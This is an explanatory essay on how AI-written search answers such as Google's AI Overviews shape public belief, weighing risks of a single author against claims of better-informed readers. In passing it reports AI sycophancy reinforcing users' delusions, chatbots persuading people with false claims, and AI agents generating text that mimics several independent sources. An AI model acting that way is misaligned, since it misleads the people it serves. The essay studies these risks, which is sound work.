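# When one AI system answers the public's questions: effects on belief, trust and the sources of information

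## How search came to write its own answers

A search engine takes a query and returns web pages that may answer it. For about twenty-five years, the result was mainly a list of links to other people's pages, ranked by the search engine. Since 2024, Google, which handles most of the world's searches, has placed a few paragraphs written on the spot by an AI system above that list for some queries. Google calls these AI Overviews. Microsoft, OpenAI and several smaller companies offer similar written answers. The company that runs such a system and sets its instructions is its operator, and a handful of operators now answer questions for billions of people.

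### Epistemic security

Researchers who worry about this development often describe it as a threat to epistemic security ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). The term entered policy debate largely through Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, a report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and its partners. They defined epistemic security as a society's ability to avert threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. They focused on crises, using workshops on invented but plausible emergencies to explore what would keep a democracy from acting on good information in time. Two years before ChatGPT, they also worried that the technologies that produce and pass on information were making it harder to judge whether any individual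 source deserves trust.

In a later project, the British think tank Demos defines epistemic security more simply, as a society's collective ability to produce and exchange trustworthy information. Together, the two definitions describe a society's ability to produce, share and assess reliable information, and to withstand threats to that ability.

GFMD, the Global Forum for Media Development, distinguishes the quality of content, which it calls information integrity, from the stability of the system through which a society comes to know anything. An imaginary case shows how much the two can differ. Suppose every household in a country owned the same encyclopaedia, and 99 of every 100 entries were right. People there would hold many true beliefs, but they would have no way to find the wrong entries, because no other book would contradict the encyclopaedia and, before long, nobody would be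 in the habit of checking. People in a neighbouring country with three worse encyclopaedias that contradicted one another would hold more false beliefs but be more likely to correct them, because each contradiction would show them where to check.

International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* points out that modern technology has made sound information easier to reach than ever before, but a society still needs people who respond in the right way to the information they receive. A low error rate in written answers would be good news, but it would not ensure that people respond to them well.

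### One query, step by step

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent 3,611 health queries to Google in September 2026 for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). In one query, a parent asks whether to call a doctor after a child has bumped their head.

Google does not show an Overview for every query. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collects what Google has disclosed about how it decides. Google aims to show an Overview where generated text adds something to the ordinary results and where its systems have high confidence in the response. It holds Overviews back on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics. It does not publish the thresholds or the list of topics, so outsiders can learn the rule only by sending queries and counting how many produce an Overview. Xu and colleagues did this and found that full questions trigger an Overview far more often than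 strings of keywords do. Because the decision depends on confidence in the response, Google may make part of it after a draft exists, though a system could also estimate its confidence from the query alone.

Google describes the next steps in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, published in November 2026. Schwartz (2026) quotes the central passages in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google's systems run the parent's query in the usual way against its index, the catalogue it builds by crawling the web. They check that the top results are relevant and pass snippets from those pages to the model. The model may then run related searches, a practice Google calls "query fan-out". For the bumped head, one search might cover the signs of concussion in toddlers and another the symptoms that call for an ambulance. Each extra search returns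 its own results, so the pages behind the answer may differ from those listed underneath it.

A custom version of Gemini then writes the answer. Gemini is Google's family of large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to generate more of it. According to Xu and colleagues, the model works with Google's ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, the company's database of facts about people, places and things. It composes its answer from the retrieved material instead of relying on what it absorbed in training. This is called grounding, and Google bases its case for the quality of Overviews on the idea that a model that has to work from real pages should invent less. The model can still add things, though. The Overview for the bumped head told the parent to keep the child awake, but Agnoli and colleagues didn't find that instruction on any of the pages it cited.

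In Google's description, the model writes the response and then cites pages that support it, a step Google calls "corroboration". The systems also choose which supporting links to show and in what form, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources, according to the document as quoted by Schwartz. The selection of links is therefore partly a design decision, and readers can't be sure that it includes everything the model drew on. Google also runs checks on a response before showing it.

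Google places the finished text above the other results, and sometimes above the advertisements too. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, says only that it appears at or near the top. In the health sample, the average Overview ran to 283 words. Google folds long ones by default, so the crawler that Xu and colleagues built had to click "Show more" to capture the whole text. The parent therefore first sees the opening of a composed answer, and has to click to read the rest or scroll down to reach the ranked list.

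### What the ranked list left to the reader

Google decided which pages appeared in its list of results and in what order, and the studies that Agnoli and colleagues cite suggest that people look at only the first three to five results. Google therefore already had a good deal of influence over what the public read.

But a list of results left some of the work to the reader. The parent sees the names of the sources, perhaps a children's hospital, a national health service and a parenting forum. The parent picks one or two, and may notice that one page says to keep the child awake and another says to let the child sleep. Comparing pages takes a few minutes and is mildly annoying, but it is a small check for errors, and for decades people did it in enormous numbers without thinking of it that way. An Overview selects and compares the pages beforehand. Where they disagree, the model can report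 the disagreement, adopt one page's advice or obscure the difference, and the reader sees the result as a single text.

Written answers also have a real advantage over a list of links. A frightened parent can type one long question with the child's age, the height of the fall and the symptoms, and get a reply that fits the case. With a list, the parent would have needed several searches and some skill in choosing them. The work that search used to leave to readers may have been valuable, but many of them did it badly or skipped it.

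A chatbot such as ChatGPT also replies in prose and may also search the web first, but people open it on purpose and know that they are addressing a machine. Xu and colleagues stress that Overviews appear inside a product that people were already using for something else. Agnoli and colleagues call this an opt-out model, meaning that people get the written answer unless they take steps to avoid it. Xu and colleagues add that many users may not realise that a machine wrote what they are reading. That is plausible, and it would matter, since people can hardly adjust their trust in an author they have not noticed. But Xu and colleagues did not test this, because they recorded what Google displayed and did not question any readers.

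### From quoted boxes to composed answers

The single answer at the top of the page is older than generative AI. In 2012 Google began to show panels of facts from its Knowledge Graph beside the results, and in 2014 it introduced featured snippets, boxes above the list that held a passage from one web page and a link to it. A featured snippet could be wrong or badly chosen, and critics complained early on about Google presenting "one true answer". But the passage came from a site outside Google, so readers could see who had published it and the site could correct it.

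AI-generated answers entered mainstream search in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot based on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. Google followed in May with a trial for volunteers called Search Generative Experience, and in May 2024 it turned the trial into AI Overviews and released them to the general public in the United States. Within days users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers, the best known of which recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and Google reduced the range of queries that produced an Overview. It later expanded the feature again. Xu and colleagues report that Overviews went from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025.

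Meanwhile, chatbots were becoming search engines. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a web search with linked sources in October 2024, at first for paying subscribers, and opened it to everyone over the following months. Google responded with AI Mode, a conversational form of search in which a written answer takes up most of the results page and the user can ask follow-up questions. Google made it generally available in the United States in May 2025, had extended it to India by July, and expanded it worldwide in October.

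These products have since become hard to tell apart. In July 2026 Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode, so that a person who starts with a summary above the links can continue into a conversation. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, a commentary on the following quarter's results, sees traditional search merging into the same product. If that continues, the AI answers that people see by default and the chatbot that they choose to use will be parts of one service.

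The model that writes the answers also changes quickly. *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced a new model for Search worldwide on 12 November 2026. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that it is now the default in AI Mode for all users and also handles the hardest questions that lead to an Overview. Xu and colleagues collected their Overviews in March and April 2026, and Agnoli and colleagues collected theirs in September. Both teams therefore measured a system that Google has since changed, and outsiders cannot tell from their data whether the change made the answers better or worse. Google can replace the model that writes these answers in a single release, whereas an encyclopaedia or a newspaper has many writers who are not all replaced at once.

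### How many people see written answers

All the available figures come from the companies. AI Overviews had 1.5 billion monthly users by the first quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, and over 2 billion by July of that year, according to Google's *Q2 earnings call*. In May 2026 Google put the number above 2.5 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported from the company's developer conference, and Agnoli and colleagues were still using that figure in October. That is roughly three in every ten people alive. Pichai reported in July 2026 that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly active users. The Gemini app, Google's chatbot, which people open deliberately, had 950 million users in July and reached 1 billion by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These groups overlap heavily, so adding them together would count many people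 two or three times.

Pichai's remarks do not define "user". By the usual industry convention, a monthly user is anyone who was shown the feature at least once in the month, so someone who scrolled past one Overview counts the same as someone who reads twenty a day and acts on them. Because Overviews appear by default, such a count measures the search engine's reach more than demand for written answers.

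Xu and colleagues saw an Overview on 13.7% of the trending American queries they sent. If that rate held for everybody and each search were an independent draw, a person who made ten searches in a month would have a 77% chance of seeing at least one Overview, and a person who made thirty would have a 99% chance. Real searches are not independent, and trending queries differ from ordinary ones, so the exact percentages should not be relied on. The general pattern is more reliable, because nearly every regular Google user would be counted in the total even if most searches still returned only links. A figure of 2.5 billion is therefore equally compatible with a public that gets most of its answers from written summaries and with one that sees them occasionally and mostly reads further down the page.

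## The view that one author for millions of readers is a danger in itself

Some scholars think a society takes a risk whenever most of its members get their knowledge from one author, however good that author is. Most complaints about AI Overviews concern bad answers, like the one about glue on pizza, but better answers would not remove the scholars' worry.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe the change as a move from navigation, in which people choose from a list of sources, to synthesis, in which they read "a singular answer delivered in one voice". They accept that this brings speed and easier access, but fear that a handful of AI search engines will determine what counts as the answer to a question. They also think the change will be hard to undo, because once billions of people expect an answer first, publishers, platforms and lawmakers will organise around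 that habit.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that generative systems are dangerous partly because they succeed. In their view, a system that searches, selects and explains in one response makes evaluation "optional". On this account, even a correct answer has a drawback, because it gives the reader no reason to practise judging.

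Many people share the general concern. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Epistemic Risks* that advances in AI threaten humanity's shared capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. The paper has thirty authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the Turing Institute report on epistemic security.

### Wihbey's feedback loop

*AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (Wihbey, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Wihbey, a media scholar at Northeastern University, wrote it shortly before Google announced AI Overviews. He starts from the idea that a democracy works by pooling what its citizens know and want, much of which nobody has written down. People know things they can't put into words. They hide unpopular preferences until they see others voicing them, and they change their minds by talking to one another. A model learns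 from text that already exists, so it misses all of this, a defect Wihbey calls "epistemic anachronism". In an interview for *AI and Epistemic Risk* (Hendrix, 2024), he said that in 2006 a model trained only on the past might well have ruled out Barack Obama as a presidential candidate.

Wihbey argues that a feedback loop makes the defect dangerous. AI systems tell people what is true and important, people act and write accordingly, and later systems learn from what they wrote. He imagines a region that has lost its newspapers and gets an AI news service instead. The service is fairly reliable, if a bit dull, and tries to quote people whom the old papers neglected. But it also decides which stories matter. Residents react to those stories, perhaps by turning up angry at a school board meeting, and the service reports their reactions. After enough rounds, it is hard to tell what the residents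 would have cared about without the service. Wihbey calls this "epistemic capture or lock-in".

He thinks it would also undermine AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. If a system has shaped the values it is meant to follow, the fact that it follows them proves very little.

Wihbey argues for the loop with a thought experiment and does not measure it. Grounding weakens the argument from anachronism for search, because an Overview can draw on pages published that morning. It does not break the loop, though, since the people who wrote those pages may have got their ideas from earlier AI answers or had an AI system write the pages. Wihbey concedes that generative AI should in theory produce better-informed citizens than any earlier era had. He told Hendrix that people had muddled through earlier scares about mass media and social media and would probably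 do so again.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a similar loop among AI systems. The researchers warn that AI systems that don't follow human standards of knowledge could cause "epistemic drift". In one of their scenarios, a system preparing a report on market sentiment picks up a fictional story about a company's collapse and repeats it as news, and other systems then spread the report further. Marchal and colleagues mostly write about future agents that pursue goals with little human input, and they also expect benefits from these agents, such as large-scale fact-checking. But they note that language models already often take the place of traditional search.

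### Scale, defaults and opacity

The argument against a single author combines four claims, each of which could be true without the others. An operator's small choices reach enormous numbers of people (scale). People receive the answer without asking for it (default exposure). Outsiders can't see why the answer came out as it did (opacity). When the answer is wrong, everyone who relies on it is wrong at the same time (correlated error). *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) similarly lists belief homogenization, unauditable authority and power concentration as separate threats.

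Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a September 2025 interview that he lost sleep over "very small decisions" about a model's behaviour that probably affect hundreds of millions of people (Roytburg, 2025, *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched*). These include when the model refuses a question, how it frames an answer and when it pushes back. He noted that ChatGPT's frequent use of em dashes had spread to people's own writing. OpenAI takes advice from philosophers and ethicists on the model's rules, but Altman said that he and the board make the final decisions.

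Scale multiplies the effects of good decisions as well as bad ones, so we can't tell from scale alone whether the outcome will be good or bad. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from the same year, Altman wrote that with so many users, a small new capability can do a great deal of good and a small misalignment a great deal of harm. He also said in the interview that he used to worry about AI concentrating influence in a few companies, but now believes that wide use has made billions of people more capable, a conclusion in which he has an obvious interest.

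The argument about defaults comes mainly from *AI-Powered Search and the Rise of Google's "Concierge Wikipedia"* (2024) by Silva, an information scientist at the University of Pittsburgh. She argues that an Overview discourages people from comparing sources because it presents a "machine-determined consensus" in a neutral tone and looks complete. Wihbey told Hendrix that the law might have to distinguish a chatbot talking to one person from an Overview, which he called "effectively public knowledge" for everyone who types a similar query. Google's user figures support the claim that Overviews reach people by default, but they don't show whether people stop comparing sources. Silva said she was inferring that effect from what she already knew about how people search, and was waiting for longer-term studies.

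In *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency*, Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey (2025) distinguish what nobody can explain about AI answers from what Google keeps secret. Even experts who understand language models in general can't say why a particular query brought up one fact and left out another. Google also withholds the data, evaluation methods and performance logs that outsiders would need to investigate. If an Overview misstates the rules of a public park, Pattison and colleagues say, nobody has a ready way to correct it, even though it lists its sources. Marchal and colleagues also acknowledge that the way current models weigh conflicting sources is largely opaque. Operators can also change which queries get AI answers without telling anyone. Aral and colleagues found Overviews on 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025, a change they could see only because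 they sent the same queries in both years.

Outsiders can still audit an opaque system by examining its outputs, so Pattison and colleagues go too far when they say that this opacity blocks outside audits. In their own example, journalists used this method to uncover racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Xu and colleagues collected Google's outputs too, as did Agnoli and colleagues. But outsiders can't obtain a record of what real users saw, or find out why Google's system produced those words.

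### A million readers and one question

Google's ranked list also operated on a huge scale, appeared by default and depended on a secret formula. The claim about correlated error most clearly distinguishes a single written answer from that list, and simple arithmetic shows how this kind of error works.

Suppose that a million readers want the answer to the same question and rely on *k* equally popular sources. Each source is wrong with probability *p*, and everyone believes the source they use. The correlation *r* measures how far the sources go wrong together. It is 0 if an error in one source tells you nothing about the others, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On average, a share *p* of readers will be wrong, however many sources there are. The number of sources affects the variance of that share, which measures how widely the result can swing around the average:

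variance = *p*(1 − *p*) × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*]

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance for a single source. Adding sources reduces only the independent part of their errors, so the formula divides 1 − *r* by *k* and leaves *r*, the shared part, unchanged.

Suppose a million readers are split evenly among 1,000 independent sources, each with a 9% chance of being wrong. On average, 90,000 readers will be wrong, with a standard deviation of about 9,000. If all the readers use one source with the same chance of error, the average is still 90,000, but there is a 91% chance that nobody is wrong and a 9% chance that all million are.

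Suppose the same million readers each ask the same 1,000 questions. They end up with about 90 million false beliefs in either case. With one source, everybody is wrong about the same 90 or so questions. With 1,000 independent sources, about nine in ten readers are right on each question, so most of the people a misled reader could ask have the right answer. If a misled reader consults a second source, the chance that it is right is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), or 91% when the sources are independent. In the one-source society, a reader who asks a neighbour hears the same mistake again, as also happened when readers shared an encyclopaedia.

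The formula treats errors as accidental. The difference between a single author and a thousand independent sources is greater when somebody wants to mislead the public, because they would need to corrupt only the one author instead of each source separately.

### Real sources copy one another

No public has ever had a thousand independent sources. Newspapers print the same agency report, and health sites paraphrase the same guideline. The table shows what happens to the million readers when sources share some of their errors. The correlations are invented to illustrate the formula.

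| Number of sources | Correlation between their errors | Standard deviation, in readers | Number of independent sources with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 91,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 157,000 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 209,000 | 1.9 |
| 1 | none | 286,000 | 1 |

Even with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand sources are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and adding more would hardly help. Since people rarely look past the first few results, the row with three sources is probably the closest to what they read when they used a ranked list. Replacing those three sources with one author raises the standard deviation by a little over a third. This does increase the risk, but by far less than the thirtyfold increase in the textbook comparison with a thousand independent sources.

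Correlated errors also limit how much competition between AI companies can help. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends the concern about a single shared algorithm to systems that share data or models and can therefore fail together. Marchal and colleagues expect a similar problem if most people come to rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives. Five operators with equal shares of the public and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would provide less variety than two independent sources. Marchal and colleagues add that AI agents might generate text that seems to come from several independent sources, in which case a careful reader who checked five pages could be relying on a single source.

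This work does not show how large *r* is, either for written answers or for the web pages they summarise. Aral and colleagues come closest to measuring it. They found that AI results vary less than traditional ones, but answers can resemble one another because they are all correct.

### When the single author is more accurate

A single author may also be wrong less often. A system that reads many pages before it answers could be more accurate than the page a hurried reader would have picked. If it were wrong 3% of the time instead of 9%, the average number of misled readers per million would fall from 90,000 to 30,000.

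Economists and computer scientists have studied this trade-off as algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a region that plants a single crop variety can lose its whole harvest to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that, without any such shock, a group's decisions can get worse overall when all its members adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than any of them would be alone.

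A made-up example, simpler than their model, shows how that can happen. Two firms are each hiring one person, and one applicant is far better than the rest. Each firm's own recruiter would spot her half the time. An algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time and near the bottom otherwise, so either firm would do better to use it. But if both firms use it, they overlook her in the same 40% of cases, whereas two recruiters judging independently would both overlook her in only 25%.

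The result does not transfer directly to people reading search results. Firms compete for applicants, so one firm can hire the person another has overlooked. Readers don't compete for true answers, and they benefit from other people's independent judgement only if they compare their conclusions or if something like an election combines their judgements. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the welfare a market can lose this way, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in such markets. The question is still open for other models.

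Whether a more accurate single author is an improvement depends on how the harm grows with the number of people who are wrong. For example, if the Overview was wrong to tell a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, each family given that advice loses a night's sleep separately, and the total harm is the sum of those losses. In such cases the author with the lowest error rate is best, even if everybody uses it. In an election, however, a false story about a candidate might not change the result if 9% of voters believe it, but very likely will if they all do.

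Suppose that harm grows with the square of the share of people misled, so that misleading twice as many people does four times the damage. The expected harm is then the variance of that share plus *p* squared, which for a single author equals its error rate. A single author would do less harm than 1,000 independent sources that are each wrong 9% of the time only if it were wrong less than about 0.8% of the time. It would do less harm than three sources with the same 9% error rate and a correlation of 0.3 if it were wrong less than about 5.2% of the time. The author that is wrong 3% of the time therefore does more harm than the ideal library and less than the three search results.

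The correlated-error argument succeeds only if most people who ask a question get substantially the same answer and believe it without looking further. Those answers must be wrong together more often than the few pages people used to open, and any gain in accuracy must be too small to compensate. That last condition is hard to meet for private questions, where the total harm is the sum of the harm to each person, and easier to meet for elections and other collective decisions. The errors must also last long enough to do damage. An operator can correct a single AI system for everyone at once, so a shared mistake that a doctor or journalist notices within hours may do little harm. The argument is strongest for mistakes that nobody notices, and these become more likely as people lose other sources that would contradict the system.

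## Two opposing views: better-informed readers, and small effects

Two groups of writers dispute the assumptions behind the argument from correlated error. Optimists expect AI answers to leave the public better informed than the open web did. Sceptics doubt the answers will change beliefs much in either direction.

### What people used to read

Optimists compare an AI system's written answer with what most people would otherwise have read. Many people opened one or two of the top search links, which might lead to a forum, a social media post or a page written to attract clicks. Most people seldom read an encyclopaedia or a medical guideline.

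Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, made this comparison for two conspiracy theories, using a week of Google results from January 2026. Believers in "chemtrails" think that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to change the weather. The "15-minute city" is a planning idea for putting daily services close to people's homes, which some conspiracy theorists treat as an elite plot to monitor and control residents. When the researchers searched as a believer might, the ranked lists included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories, while the Overviews generally debunked them. The debunking was thin, often just a statement that the theory was misinformation, and 12.5% of the Overviews about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Even so, someone who had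 heard one of these rumours and looked it up would usually have learned more from the Overview than from one of those videos.

A chatbot can also answer a single long, clumsy question, so it may most help people who were worst at searching. Chatbots save some time as well. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that people researching two political topics needed about 18 minutes with a chatbot and 20 with a search engine.

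Google's defence of Overviews is that they are grounded in its own top-ranked results, as its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) explains. In *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024), published after the jokes about glue on pizza, Google claimed that because of this grounding, Overviews don't generally make things up as other language-model products might. It blamed most errors on misread queries, misread phrasing on web pages or a shortage of good pages. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a spokesperson told The Deep View that Overviews meet the same quality standard as every other Search feature, and dismissed an outside accuracy test partly because its questions did not resemble real searches.

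This describes how Google makes the answers but doesn't show how good they are. It also implies that an Overview built on poor results will probably be poor too. A Google spokesperson quoted by Kasianenko and colleagues said that Overviews, like traditional search, are meant to match web content to the words in a query. That may be why searches for "15 minute city segregation" and "15-minute cities" can produce rather different answers.

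### Television, social media and language models

*Pro-social media*, an early 2026 essay by the journalist Matthews, offers a broader reason for optimism. It distinguishes between media that make people's views of reality diverge and media that make them converge. The printing press made them diverge in sixteenth-century Europe, partly because scholars could now compare contradictory texts side by side. Social media did so again by giving each user a different feed. American network television made them converge. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were tuned to the news on one of three channels, which covered it very similarly.

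Matthews thinks language models resemble television in this respect. Companies train them on much the same text, and they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user supplies context. He noticed this in replies from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Musk had claimed that Good tried to run people over. When users asked Grok about the video of the shooting, its replies contradicted his claim.

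The British philosopher Dan Williams welcomes the change because it would give experts more influence. He wrote, in a line Matthews quotes, that social media "democratised information" while language models "technocratise it". Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage* summarises his March 2026 essay, in which he blames likes, reposts and engagement algorithms for turning political commentary into a performance. He argues that companies instead build language models to be accurate and useful, and that a model can take one person through the evidence and address their particular doubts, which no mass medium could do.

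Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) explains why this might last. A social network loses nothing when a video about the flat Earth spreads, and profits if the video holds people's attention longer than a lecture on astrophysics. A company that sells a model to law firms and banks will lose customers if the model makes things up, and it would have trouble building one that reasons carefully at work and panders to people at home. Chatbots are also patient and polite, and people can change their minds in a private chat without public embarrassment.

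The commercial argument is weaker for Google Search than for a model sold to law firms, because readers pay nothing for Overviews and advertisers pay for the results page. Google also sells Gemini, the model family behind Overviews, to businesses, so ordinary readers should get some of the accuracy that business customers pay for. They may not get all of it, since an operator has reason to use a cheaper model for billions of free answers. Patience matters only if people ask a second question, and someone glancing at an Overview may never ask one.

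### How far the models agree with one another and with experts

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied nearly 1.7 million fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to two AI bots, Grok and Perplexity. On posts that both bots rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. The study also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. The version of Grok that developers use did better, and did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers.

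Vox finds these results encouraging, and they are up to a point, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models all give the same account of reality. The data may understate how often the models agree, because people tend to ask for a fact-check when a claim is disputed, so easy claims would be rare in the sample. Professional fact-checkers disagreed on more than a third of the comparisons, so there may be no expert consensus on many of the questions people ask these bots.

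In a Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (2026), Burn-Murdoch tested the most widely used chatbots on policy and social questions and concluded that they all nudge people away from the most extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable". Even if Burn-Murdoch's figures are right, moving people towards the middle doesn't necessarily move them towards the truth. For example, someone who took a moderate position on whether vaccines cause autism would be wrong.

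The optimists know that a consensus can be bad. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the American South to challenge segregation. A few years later, after the national mood had changed, Smith could have said the same things without trouble. Convergence could also make experts' honest mistakes harder to detect, according to Vox. Williams warns that expert opinion is sometimes wrong. According to Hvylya, he calls his whole thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own extensive use of language models.

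Matthews's main reservation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Over a long conversation, it could make people's beliefs diverge again, and in extreme cases it has reinforced delusions. Sycophancy has little room to develop in a single Overview, but it matters more as Google turns search into a conversation.

Matthews and Williams accept much of what Wihbey and Aral fear, namely that a few systems will explain the world to most people. They disagree about what those systems are replacing.

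### Why the effects might be small

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, some people predicted that generative AI would transform public opinion, and others disputed this. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) examined the fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personalized. On the first, they argued that people's appetite for misinformation limits how much they consume, and that it was already plentiful. On the second, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of their paper, notes that polish can be a disadvantage when producers of misinformation want it to look authentic. On the third, better AI does little to improve the systems that deliver personalized messages to the right people, and most recipients don't pay attention to them.

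Earlier alarms had faded in a similar way. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalised feeds and search results would seal people inside "filter bubbles", and many commentators blamed fake news for the outcome of the 2016 American election. In 2019 Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of the American Twitter users in their sample accounted for 80% of the exposures to fake news sources. During the 2020 campaign, a team led by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan cut the like-minded content in thousands of users' Facebook feeds by about a third, and the users' political attitudes did not measurably change.

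The same sceptics have since looked at generative AI in real elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the outsized effects predicted for 2024 did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (May 2026), Nyhan, Pan and two other political scientists expect AI mostly to reinforce what people already read and do. They argue that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to bring about on a large scale.

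Much of this work concerns false content pushed at people who did not ask for it. A written answer reaches people who have just typed a question, so the point about inattention applies much less to them. The 2024 elections are also weak evidence about AI search, which was new to most people that year and has improved a lot since.

The point about prior beliefs applies better to politics than to most other searches. A voter who has supported one party for thirty years won't switch because of a paragraph on a results page. In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. But a parent whose child has bumped their head has no committed view about concussion, and is likely to believe the first calm and competent reply. On questions like that, sceptics have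 much less reason to expect small effects.

People still use many sources. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed people just after the British election of July 2024, and 54% said they had got political information from television in the previous four weeks, compared with 9% from a chatbot. The habitual chatbot users in India and the United States interviewed for CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization* (2026) mostly moved back and forth between chatbots, news sites, search engines and official sources. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) still describes the share of the public that gets news directly from chatbots as small but growing. It cites a six-country survey by Simon and colleagues in which weekly use of generative AI tools rose from 18% to 34% in a year.

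These surveys probably understate how much people read AI-written answers. Someone who looked up a party's tax policy and read only the AI Overview would very likely report using internet search, as 29% of the British sample did.

### What can correct people can also mislead them

The optimists and the sceptics can't both be entirely right. Vox reports that a 2024 study found a chatbot can talk people out of a conspiracy theory, so it can presumably talk them into one too. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on two large persuasion studies, reports that false claims persuaded people just as well as true ones.

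An operator could shift people's opinions without lying. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes research in which factually accurate history summaries slightly shifted readers' opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that effect from what its authors believe was the first experiment on summaries in search results. But short texts probably persuade less than conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, instructed models to change people's political opinions, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message. Their figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points out of 100.

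An optimist can reply that a tool's power to mislead is weak evidence of how often it will. A hospital could poison its patients, yet going to hospital is usually a good idea, because the staff have strong reasons to treat people well and somebody would notice if they didn't. AI companies likewise sell accuracy, and millions of users can spot a model that starts producing propaganda. This reply works well against the fear of crude falsehoods, but less well against a slight and steady slant in what an answer stresses or omits, which few readers would notice and which might do the operator no harm. It also assumes that the company is free to choose. Vox describes a hypothetical authoritarian government that forces the major platforms to support its version of events, and Nyhan and colleagues, who expect small effects in general, count state control over AI development among the ways AI could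 affect politics most.

Sceptics also answer the optimists by arguing that a source that barely changes people's beliefs can't teach them much either. Both sides can cite the best-known trial, in which Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had participants research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine. The two tools raised participants' knowledge by about the same amount. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse". That is true compared with what participants knew beforehand, but so did search, so the trial shows no advantage for AI except speed. It doesn't prove that the two are equally good either, because the margin of error leaves room for search to have been better by about a third of the average gain in knowledge, or for chatbots to have been better by about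 half of it.

Learning from AI in this way may not make people better judges. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI weakened false beliefs but built no lasting skill in telling true from false. Optimists can accept this as long as the answers stay good. Quattrociocchi and others, who fear that readers will stop practising their judgement, predicted something close to this.

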